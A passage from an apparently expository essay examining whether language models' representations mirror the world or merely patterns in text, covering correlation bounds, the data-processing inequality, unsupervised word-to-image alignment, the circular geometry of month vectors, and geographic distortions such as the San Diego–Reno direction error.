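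Let *r*₁ be the correlation between distances in the world and distances in the text, and *r*₂ the correlation between distances in the text and distances in the model. The correlation between world and model then lies within

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves this by splitting the world's distances into a linear function of the text's distances and a remainder uncorrelated with them, and splitting the model's distances the same way. The linear parts contribute *r*₁*r*₂ to the correlation between the world's distances and the model's. The two remainders may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated with each other, so they can contribute anything between the two extremes of the second term.

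Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, uses the fact that a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26°, so two such steps can end up to 52° from the start, where the correlation is about 0.62. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to nearly 46°, so two steps can end slightly more than 90° from the start, where the correlation is negative.

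| Correlation at each step | Lowest possible from world to model | If the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

Two equal correlations guarantee a positive overall correlation only if both are above about 0.71. Researchers report many lower scores as good matches. Two steps as strong as the 0.62 that Cowley and colleagues found for water and temperature would guarantee only that the overall correlation is at least −0.23. The formula also applies to rank correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.

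The correlation falls to its lowest possible value only if the remainders conflict, and there is usually no reason to expect that. The LessWrong post shows that *r*₁*r*₂ is the average result when nothing else is known about the three sets of figures. This average can serve as the baseline for a test. Suppose researchers count how often pairs of cities appear together in the text. These counts correlate at 0.5 with real distances, and the model's distances correlate at 0.5 with the counts. We would then expect the model's distances to correlate at 0.25 with the real ones. If they correlate at 0.4 instead, the model has probably learned about distance from something in the text that the counts miss, such as reported journey times. This would be some evidence against the idea that the model's distances match the real ones only because they match the counts.

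Researchers often turn a correlation into a measure of difference by subtracting it from 1, which hides how much structure two mappings can lose. Two correlations of 0.9 become two differences of 0.1, but the world-to-model correlation can be as low as 0.62, a difference of 0.38. The triangle inequality would limit that difference to 0.2. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that several standard measures, including representational similarity analysis, violate this inequality. They repair one of them by converting its average correlation into an angle.

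### What similarity scores leave out

The formula applies only if both studies used the same items and the same measure of the text. Even then, we can't tell from two high scores which relations survived, because the same correlation can arise in different ways.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with a single added pixel whose position gave away the category. The second network relied completely on the pixel and performed at about chance without it. But they had arranged the pixel positions so that the distances between them resembled the distances between categories in the first network, and on images with the pixel, the similarity score between the two networks was close to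 the maximum. Another network, which relied on a small added patch, matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

The scores fell when the test images lacked the pixel or patch, so they depended on the choice of test items. The same could happen with cities. In a sample where neighbouring cities also trade the most, a model that had learned only about trade would seem to have learned distances. Its score would drop if the sample included Lisbon and Rio de Janeiro, which have close ties across an ocean.

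A score can also stay the same while a network's internal organisation changes. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed some of them to develop units that specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. The similarity score was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, a difference well within chance. But a measure based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance fell from 0.958 to 0.502 when it was used to compare how individual units responded. The specialised networks were also somewhat worse at recognising blurred digits. This is a serious gap for anyone who thinks that a correspondence represents only what the system uses it for, because the score doesn't reflect differences in how the networks do the task.

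Low similarity scores can also be misleading. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks doing the same fairly complex calculation can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only simple features. Simple features tend to take up more of a network's activity, so they dominate the comparison.

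Some criticisms of the method have less force for language models. Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, argues that similar results can support incompatible conclusions about the brain, partly because different assumptions about noise can reverse those conclusions. Researchers can read a language model's activations without measurement noise. Where independent measurements of the world exist, as with latitude, they can also compare the model with the world directly, without chaining scores.

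### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on the whole chain. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much learning *Y* reduces our uncertainty about *X* on average, measured in bits. Let *X* be the facts about the world, *Y* the whole training text and *Z* the trained model. If the model depends on those facts only through the text, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

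This is the data-processing inequality. Someone who already has the text learns nothing more about the world from the model, so the two together provide *I*(*X*; *Y*). The model alone can't provide more than that.

Some questions have two equally likely answers, such as which of two towns is further north. On such a question, a book that is right 90 per cent of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information. If a model copies the book's answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the book's, it is right 82 per cent of the time and provides about 0.32 bits. The 82 per cent includes the 1 per cent of cases where the model miscopies a wrong answer into a right one.

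A model can output statements that nobody wrote without violating the inequality. A table of coordinates for a thousand cities determines nearly half a million distances, most of which no writer has stated. A model that calculates them adds no information in this technical sense, although its answers may be new to everyone who reads them. The inequality also doesn't limit a model to what any one writer knew, because *Y* is everything that all the writers wrote.

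### Averaging over describers

Suppose *n* people estimate the distance from Lisbon to Madrid. Each estimate contains an error *b* that everyone shares and a separate error, independent of the others, with variance *v* and an average of zero. The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *v*/*n*.

If each person's own error is typically 50 km, averaging a hundred estimates reduces it to about 5 km. But if they all relied on a milestone that was off by 30 km, the average is still wrong by about 30 km, however many people contribute.

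Language models can do something like taking a vote, though they don't usually average numbers. Training teaches a model roughly how often writers continue a passage in each way, and users can set it to choose the most common continuation nearly every time (sampling at a low temperature). If writers make different mistakes, the right answer can be the most common one even when most writers are wrong.

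In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models on online games, using only players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500 at low temperature, which favors the most common moves. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a good move may be more common than any particular blunder. The advantage disappeared when the models chose moves in proportion to how often players made them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that copies the players' mixture of moves can't do better than the best player.

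A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. In positions that came up often, these players' moves varied less than those of weaker players, and Zhang and colleagues think this left less for voting to correct. The result fits the formula, since voting doesn't help with mistakes that most players share.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a similar test with facts. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that a model could not have learned them earlier, and simulated experts who wrote about them. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made random errors on the rest. A model trained on a hundred such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about twenty experts gave the right answer, while the other eighty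 were split among many wrong ones.

Real writers often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, so the majority can be wrong. But they found that with enough experts who mostly wrote about their own subjects, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. Such specialisation helps with navigation, because sailors write more about currents than most people do, but it helps less with subjects on which uninformed people write as much as informed ones.

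Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that required combining two facts, when no single expert knew both. A model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on simple word statistics. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly. A model can therefore combine what different people know, but in this experiment it was much less reliable at this than at recalling single facts.

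Books are less independent than the simulated experts, because writers copy from each other. If a hundred atlases all rely on five surveys, averaging the atlases reduces the surveyors' separate errors only about as much as averaging the five surveys would.

For the four cities, this could decide which one the model places nearest to Rome. Suppose the model learns from a hundred independent guidebooks instead of one, and averaging reduces *e*₁ from 100 km to 10 km. Two distances are then sure to keep their order if they differ by more than 2(10 + 100) = 220 km. Rome's distances to Athens and Madrid differ by 310 km, so Athens stays nearest. If all hundred guidebooks took their distances from the same faulty atlas, *e*₁ would still be 100 km, and the model could still put Madrid closer.

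## Whether structure alone can match words to things

Comparing a model's distances with real ones normally requires someone to specify which internal point corresponds to which city. Unsupervised alignment matches the points of two geometries without paired examples, using only the distances within each.

Suppose someone erased the city names from the real distances and from the invented model's distances in the guidebook example. Of the 24 ways to pair the model's four points with the four cities, the correct one has the smallest average mismatch, 120 km over the six distances. The next best, which swaps Lisbon with Madrid, averages 393 km. Choosing the pairing with the smallest mismatch would therefore attach every name to the right city, even though the model wrongly puts Madrid closer to Rome than Athens is.

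### Symmetry

Matching words to things by structure alone fails if the arrangement is perfectly regular. Suppose twelve hues are equally spaced round a circle. Of the 479,001,600 ways to pair them with twelve colour words, 24 get every distance right, because turning the circle by any number of places, with or without flipping it first, leaves the distances unchanged. One of these pairings matches "red" with the hue opposite red. Measuring the distances more precisely would not help, since they already fit exactly.

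Only irregularities can show which match between words and hues is correct. If one hue is more vivid than the others, and so lies further from the centre, two matches remain, the correct one and its mirror image. If one hue instead lies slightly too far round the circle, only the correct match remains. The irregularity must also be large compared with the errors in the two geometries. If the hue is out of place by 2° and a model misplaces hues by 5°, the best-fitting match may well be wrong.

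Colours as people see them seem to be irregular enough for structure alone to match them. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a set of 93 colours. It used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged how different the two colours in a pair looked. The researchers asked OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours, giving each as a hex code, such as #FF0000, that specifies amounts of red, green and blue. They then searched for the matching between the human and model colours with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein mismatch, using the colour labels only to score the result. A random matching would get about 1 per cent of the colours right.

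| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB (a standard measure of colour difference) | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (distances between the colour codes) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The correlation for LAB is nearly as high as the one for GPT-4, but LAB's geometry is almost useless for finding the match. A high correlation between labelled items is therefore poor evidence that the items could be matched without their labels. The low score for RGB also suggests that GPT-4 did more than measure distances between the codes in the prompt.

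However, Kawakita and colleagues matched one set of judgements with another, as Shepard and Chipman did, and did not compare internal states. GPT-4 may also have learned about colour partly from images. The researchers also point out that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models presumably learned mostly from English.

### How the search works

The number of ways to pair 93 colours has 145 digits, so no program can try them all. Programs start from a guess and improve it. One common method, Wasserstein Procrustes, alternates between two steps:

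1. Given a rotation of one geometry onto the other, pair the points so that partners lie as close together as possible overall.
2. Given those pairs, find the rotation that brings partners closest together.

Each step improves the fit, but the search can get stuck at a poor match that neither step improves, so the result depends heavily on the starting guess. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) first sort each geometry into thirty clusters and match the clusters by the similarities among them. For cities, this would be like matching the continents before the towns.

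Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took another approach to translating between the vectors of different text models. Their program, vec2vec, learns to produce vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from genuine ones. In one test, its translations had an average cosine of 0.87 with the right vectors, and the right vector was the nearest one 95 per cent of the time. A simpler method reached a cosine of 0.85, but the right vector was almost never the nearest, so a high average cosine does not show that individual vectors have been matched correctly.

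Translating between text models shows that their geometries are alike, but both geometries come from text. A critic can object, as with the matching of English and German, that the geometries match because the models share patterns of word use. Photographs are a better test because they don't come from text.

### Why pictures and words might share a geometry

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which prompted much of the recent work on unsupervised alignment. They claimed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, text and photographs are shadows of reality, and better models supposedly recover more of that reality.

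Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a review of work on text, vision, sound and brain recordings, explain the argument behind the claim. It starts from an idealised world of events, which every kind of data records completely and without confusing one event with another. For events *a* and *b*, the quantity

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and appear together in 5 per cent, they occur together five times as often as chance, so the value is log 5. A photo archive and a diary that both recorded every scene would give the same value. Some common training methods push the products between a model's vectors towards these values. With enough data, a picture model and a text model would then have the same geometry, apart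 from a rotation.

Real diaries and archives leave most things out, and much writing records no scene at all. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, words for serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. They accept that different kinds of data share a structure but deny that it must be the structure of fundamental reality. Their explanation is that people produce the texts, images and recordings, which all reflect patterns in human experience.

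The evidence in their review also varies. In one study, researchers predicted brain recordings for words from GPT-2's vectors, even for words they had not used to fit the mapping. In another, the correlation between word vectors and brain responses to stories was positive but under 0.1. Many of the studies used paired examples, so they show that two geometries are similar, but not that anyone could match them without such pairs.

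Later tests weakened the claim that models are converging. With photographs, Gröger and colleagues found growing agreement about neighbours but not about distances, and the same pattern appeared with video. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that even agreement about a fixed number of neighbours falls as the collection grows. In a small collection, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may be dogs of any breed, but in a huge one they are all spaniels, which pictures and words may order differently. More detailed captions improved agreement, but only up to a point.

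Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, are more favourable to the hypothesis. They found that newer and more capable language models still agree more with vision models, provided that the captions are clean and informative, but much less than two models of the same kind of data agree with each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the findings conflict partly because researchers use criteria of different strength. The original hypothesis is that whole geometries agree, but the main evidence for it was overlap between neighbours, which is much easier to achieve.

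*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the hypothesis needs an account of what determines a state's content. Without one, a chance correlation may be mistaken for representation. This objection would remain even if the geometries agreed perfectly.

### Matching photographs with words

Bender and Koller described a version of their thought experiment in which a model learns from English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They asked whether the model could say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* that Bender and Koller's argument fails if researchers can align text and vision models with few or no matched text-image pairs.

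They compared fourteen language models with fourteen vision models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs, and a language model's vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They used the correct pairs for 70 per cent of the concepts to find the rotation that best aligned the two sets of vectors, then tested it on the rest. With the best pair of models, the correct word was among the hundred nearest, out of 79,059 candidates, for 64 per cent of concepts, and was the nearest for about one in twenty. When they shuffled the words, the correct word was among the hundred nearest for about 0.1 per cent of concepts.

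The match was better for larger language models and for words with a single meaning. The vision models that did best had learned from human labels, but models trained on photographs without labels also did far better than chance. As few as 297 pairs were enough to find a useful rotation, but with no pairs, every method tested failed. The methods could recover the correct rotation from a deliberately damaged version, so the difficulty may have been finding a good starting point.

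Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, matched words to things on a small scale without using known pairs. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the team matched up to 100 per cent of the classes in a set of ten, which is small enough for a computer to try all 3,628,800 pairings. The team also developed a way to pick sets of classes that were likely to match, so we can't infer from their best results how well an arbitrary set would do.

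By October 2026, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues could match large collections of individual photographs and captions. No photograph's own caption was in the text they used for the match. They tested the match on new photographs by measuring the share of captions that ranked above the correct one. Chance would give 0.5, and their average was 0.154, which would put the correct caption about 155th in a list of a thousand. When the photographs and captions came from different collections, the average rose to 0.236. Their method usually found the right type of scene or broad category of object but missed the details. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 0.0006.

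A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on this by combining models. Every vision model had processed the same photographs, so the researchers knew which points corresponded across the vision models and could merge them into one geometry. They did the same for the text models, then matched the two merged geometries without any image-text pairs. Matching one vision model with one text model failed, with an error above 0.05, in 68 of 105 trials. Matching the merged geometries never failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.0099, which places the correct match about eleventh in a list of a thousand. Merging may help because the models' individual distortions partly cancel.

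However, the method failed completely on medical scans and on descriptions of molecules. When Yin and colleagues supplied the correct pairs, they could align both fairly well, with errors of 0.15 and 0.056. Without the pairs, wrong matches scored higher than the correct ones on the criterion for a good match. More computing power would not help, since even a perfect search for the highest score would return a wrong match. This resembles the case of the hue whose displacement is smaller than the model's error.

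Someone with only the two geometries may not notice such a failure. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues found that similar geometries are easier to match, but their measures of similarity require known pairs. Yin and colleagues propose checking whether other models produce the same matches. For the scans and molecules, the agreement was barely above chance, a correct sign that the matches were unreliable.

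### Arrangements that repeat

The work on water and temperature by Cowley and colleagues suggests another difficulty, since words from different domains can have similar arrangements. The researchers also compared words for war with words for argument, food with ideas, and size with importance. Each pair of domains had similar arrangements, even though the texts contained only the literal senses of the words. "Attack" is related to other war words somewhat as "criticise" is related to other argument words. The results for five professions, such as medicine and law, were mostly inconclusive. The researchers chose the pairs themselves because testing every pairing would have taken too much computing.

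Language models arrange some very different subjects in similar ways, which helps with drawing analogies but makes it harder to match words to things. Given photographs of battles without captions, a program might find that words for argument fit almost as well as words for war. A larger set of concepts should make this less likely, because the structure of a whole vocabulary has fewer close matches than the structure of a small part of it. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Brett Roads and Bradley Love, who found that the correct match becomes easier to recognise as the number of concepts grows.

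### Removing the shared source

These experiments count against the claim that every way of pairing words with things is as good as any other. Under Newman's argument, a critic can invent a relation that suits a wrong pairing. But the researchers fixed the measure of similarity before looking for a match, and the best-scoring matches for everyday photographs were usually close to correct. Søgaard's claim that text contains enough to work out what words refer to depends on this result, which did not hold for the scans and molecules.

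But the program matched words with photographs, and people shaped both. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues overlook this when they say that language and vision models have independent training data and that "the only common source of bias is the world". Visitors to Lisbon photograph its trams and tiled walls, guidebooks describe them, and both mostly ignore the ring road. The two geometries could then agree because they reflect the same human interests. Ramidi and Scharp add that cameras usually shoot from human eye level and record only visible light. Taking captions from a different collection doesn't remove any of these human influences.

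Researchers could remove much of the human choice in what gets photographed by putting cameras in random places, pointed in random directions and set on a timer. They would train a vision model on these pictures without labels or captions, match it with a text-trained model, and use human labels only to score the result. They would then repeat the procedure with the same number of ordinary photographs. If the random pictures matched the text about as well, human choices of what to photograph could not explain much of the earlier success. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the random pictures might contain too much sea and grass.

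A simulated world would avoid that problem. Ramidi and Scharp suggest one in which researchers know all the facts and generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from them. Researchers could give the simulated photographers and writers different interests without changing the world. If the match held up as those interests diverged, it would have come from the world, but if it disappeared, it would have come mainly from what the photographers and writers had both chosen to record.

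Cities could provide a test, because satellites can measure the distances between several hundred of them without relying on what people write about them. Researchers could remove the names from a text-trained model's points for the same cities and try to match the points to the cities using distances alone. People would still have chosen which places to count as cities, but not how far apart they are. Cities are scattered irregularly enough that symmetry should not make several matches fit equally well. Success would depend on whether the model's distances follow those on the ground closely enough or mostly reflect language and fame.

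## What the model follows where descriptions and the world differ

Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a model that followed only writers' habits would often arrange cities much as they are arranged in the world. The best-known findings about maps inside language models come from cases like this, where writers' habits match geography. Cases where the two differ could show which one a model follows, but researchers have tested only a few.

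### From newspapers to Llama-2

*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) looked for 50 large US cities in samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from the mid-1990s. It used latent semantic analysis to give each word a list of 300 numbers based on the paragraphs the word appears in. Two cities get similar lists if they appear in similar contexts, even if no paragraph mentions both. A scaling program then turned the similarities into a flat map.

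One axis of this map correlated with real longitude, at 0.61 for the *Wall Street Journal* and about 0.3 for the other two papers. The other axis correlated with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated with the real ones above 0.8. The newspapers therefore contained a rough map, much less accurate than the students'. The newspaper map could also have come out upside down, because the method could not distinguish a layout from its mirror image. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes this point about the early work in general.

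In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how similar 18 colours look with how similarly language models represent their common English names. They measured the colours' similarity in LAB, a colour space based on human perception, and the words' similarity using the vectors that models such as BERT, trained only on text, gave them in sentences. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities reached 0.26 for BERT, and shuffling the colours removed it. But fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, reached 0.23. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases matched perception less well, perhaps because a phrase like "red tape" contains no information about how red looks.

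Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in language models, with the larger ones doing best. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found much more in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, along with places in the United States and New York City, artworks and news headlines. They then used linear probes to estimate each item's coordinates or date. For the largest model, the probes explained 91 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world and 84 per cent of the variance in the historical figures' years of death, but only 36 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of places within New York City.

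Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether the world map might come from the probe rather than the model. A model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn from its training data where each country lies. To test this, they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which they called weak evidence that the model had a map.

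### What fixed word vectors already contain

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the tests on places and historical figures using fixed word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors summarise which words occur near each other, and a word's vector is the same in every sentence. The table shows the results for places. The "entity" vectors come from Wikipedia, with one for each article, so two towns with the same name have separate vectors.

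| Source of the vectors | Variance explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 79% / 79% | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 89% / 90% | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Guessing the average position of a place's true country would explain about 96 per cent of the variance. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors therefore comes from encoding the right country, which word associations could provide. For instance, the vectors of places further east were closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors of western places were closer to those of "Purdue" and "UCLA". Similarly, for historical figures, the probes mostly recovered the century.

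Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a map from associations between words, though one of the additional tests is more favourable to the map. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's vectors everything that a place's country could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to contain some finer geographic information that the simple word vectors lack, although this could still come from richer patterns of word use.

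When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position. This is a harsh test because the probe has to predict coordinates in a part of the world where it has seen no examples. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 for longitude, after accounting for longitude being circular. But the names in that test included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so knowing where countries lie could explain much of the result. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different task, in which a model has to describe locations its own training data did not cover.

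### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie in order around a circle, and those for historical years lie along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces both shapes to a regularity in text. The paper begins with models that learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The dot products between such a model's vectors approximate *M*, the same logarithmic measure of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict that is used in the argument for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

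In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the value of *M* for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. January and March occur together about as much above chance as June and August do. This is the symmetry in the title, and it leads to a circle in three steps:

1. Put the values of *M* for the months in a table with twelve rows and twelve columns. Because only the gap between months matters, each row is the row above moved one place along, with the last entry brought round to the front.
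2. For any table like this, the main patterns of variation are waves, which go round the year once, twice, three times and so on.
3. The slowest wave is the largest. It has a cosine part and a sine part, so month number *t* gets the coordinates cos(30° × *t*) and sin(30° × *t*), apart from a scale factor. Those twelve points form a circle.

The faster waves add ripples. If the association between two months falls to about 37 per cent of its value with every three months between them, the once-a-year wave accounts for about three times as much variation as the twice-a-year wave.

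Years don't repeat, so their sequence doesn't loop from 2000 back to 1800. The slowest wave mostly rises from the earliest years to the latest, which puts them roughly in order, and the next wave bends the line into an open curve. A linear probe can recover a date by adding several waves together. Karkada and colleagues also calculated the patterns that the 48 contiguous US states should show if their co-occurrence depended only on the distance between them. Word vectors and a language model showed similar patterns.

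They then deleted the evidence that seemed most important, the entry for every pair of months in the table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia. This left the table as if no sentence had ever mentioned two months together. Deleting the sentences instead would also have removed some links between months and other words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving aside May, which has other uses. The new vectors were even enough to largely reconstruct the deleted values.

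Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year. "Ski" occurs more in passages about winter, and "beach" in passages about summer. Suppose each word *i* has its own season *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time of year *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)],

where *P*(*i*) is its average probability over the year, and *g* is largest at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Averaged over the year, how far any two words exceed chance depends only on the gap between their seasons, so the symmetry follows. Since thousands of words vary with the season, deleting 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects the main waves. In another test, a few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

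*Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that traditional word-vector models could rebuild a map only if city names occurred together. The study controlled which words appeared together, so its texts may have lacked the many other words that indicate location in ordinary writing.

Defenders of the text-only view can cite the circle as evidence, because the derivation starts from word counts and a program that has only those counts produces the same shape. Those who think that models represent the world can ask why the counts have this symmetry. "Ski" appears with "December" because of snow, and the time of year, which isn't a fact about words, best explains thousands of separate counts.

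But the hidden variable is the season a passage is about, which need not match the weather where it was written. Australians send Christmas cards with snow on them in midsummer. If Australian writing linked December with snow for the same reason, the season recovered from it would partly reflect a European custom. Karkada and colleagues' result is good evidence that something besides the pairings of month names shapes the circle, but it doesn't settle whether a model's states represent that something or the pattern it leaves in text.

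### San Diego and Reno

Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, California, although most of California lies west of Nevada. When people draw the direction from San Diego to Reno from memory, most draw it as north-east instead of north-west. *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (Stevens and Coupe, 1978) proposes that people make such errors because they store the relation between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state, and otherwise infer it from how the larger units are arranged.

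If the world's structure passes through text into the model, the model should place Reno on the correct side, because many true facts about each city, such as coordinates and road distances, are in print. The text-only view, at least in its broader version, predicts that a model will repeat the error people make. If text gives knowledge only of relations, the limits of text can't explain the error, since directions are relations. If content depends on use, training on ratings for truth could correct the error, but training on prediction alone does not reward correcting it. The view that reference passes down chains of users does not predict which answer a model will give. It implies only that a model that gets the direction wrong is wrong about Reno.

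Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 the question ten times each. GPT-3.5 was right eight times, GPT-4 twice and Llama-2 never. The test had seven questions like this one, where the larger units suggest the wrong answer, and seven where they don't. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on the misleading questions and 86 per cent on the rest. The other two models scored 16 and 7 per cent on the misleading questions and nearly 90 per cent on the rest.

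These figures exaggerate the effect, because the scoring compares latitudes and longitudes as on a flat map. All three models were marked wrong every time on the directions from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto, from Rome to Philadelphia and from Monaco to Chicago. Toronto is south of Portland, so Fulman and colleagues counted "northeast" as wrong, but the shortest route sets off slightly north of east because such routes curve towards the pole. The shortest routes from Rome and Monaco set off north-west, which was the models' usual answer. Without these three questions, GPT-4 was right 23 times out of 40 on the misleading questions, and the three models together 39 times out of 120. These scores are still well below those on the other questions, and the Reno question is unaffected, since Reno is north-west of San Diego by either measure.

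In a follow-up, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Fulman and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether Pittsburgh or New Haven is closer to Philadelphia. It always chose Pittsburgh, which is in the same state but about 200 km further away. It also always answered that San Diego is further west than Fresno, when the reverse is true. This second error probably arises because San Diego is on what people call the West Coast. The arrangement of states can't explain it, since both cities are in California.

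The models may have copied this mistake from people, or they could have made it themselves from true sentences. "California is west of Nevada" is a fair summary, but anyone who applies it to San Diego and Reno will wrongly place San Diego farther west. Fulman and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish copied errors from those caused by simplified descriptions or a model's own associations. Researchers could separate copying from the other two causes by training a model on true statements about invented states and cities, with no human guesses about direction. If the model still made errors like the one about Reno, it could not have copied them.

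Fulman and colleagues also report that GPT-4 could give the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto while getting the direction wrong by their measure. On the view that content depends on use, accurate coordinates aren't enough if the model doesn't use them to answer the question. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models doing relational reasoning mostly stored links between pairs of things and combined them when needed, without placing everything in one coordinate system. They could also implant false memories by altering the stored links, which changed the models' answers predictably. If models store geography like this too, a model could contain correct facts about San Diego and Reno without having a single map that places San Diego east of Reno.

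The models in the Reno tests date from 2023 and early 2024 and had to answer with only a direction. A newer model that writes out its reasoning could compare the coordinates first, so a correct answer would reveal little about its internal geometry. A better test would apply a probe like Gurnee and Tegmark's to many pairs of cities like San Diego and Reno and check whether the model's internal points put the cities in their real order or the order people expect.

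### Places that people seldom describe

Language models make more mistakes about places that people write little about. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) had models reconstruct recorded journeys and found worse results for Africa, the Middle East, South America, South Asia and Oceania than for Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. For some models, the gap between Africa and North America reached 50 per cent. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models invented fewer answers about New York than about London or Beijing, and more about less represented areas.

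All the views that make predictions about accuracy predict this gap, because a model has less to learn from where there is less text. The direction of the errors would be more informative than regional scores, which don't separate two possible explanations. If scarce text simply makes a model's map less precise, little-described towns should be misplaced in all directions. If the model follows writers' interests, it should place them too close to the famous places that people mention them with.

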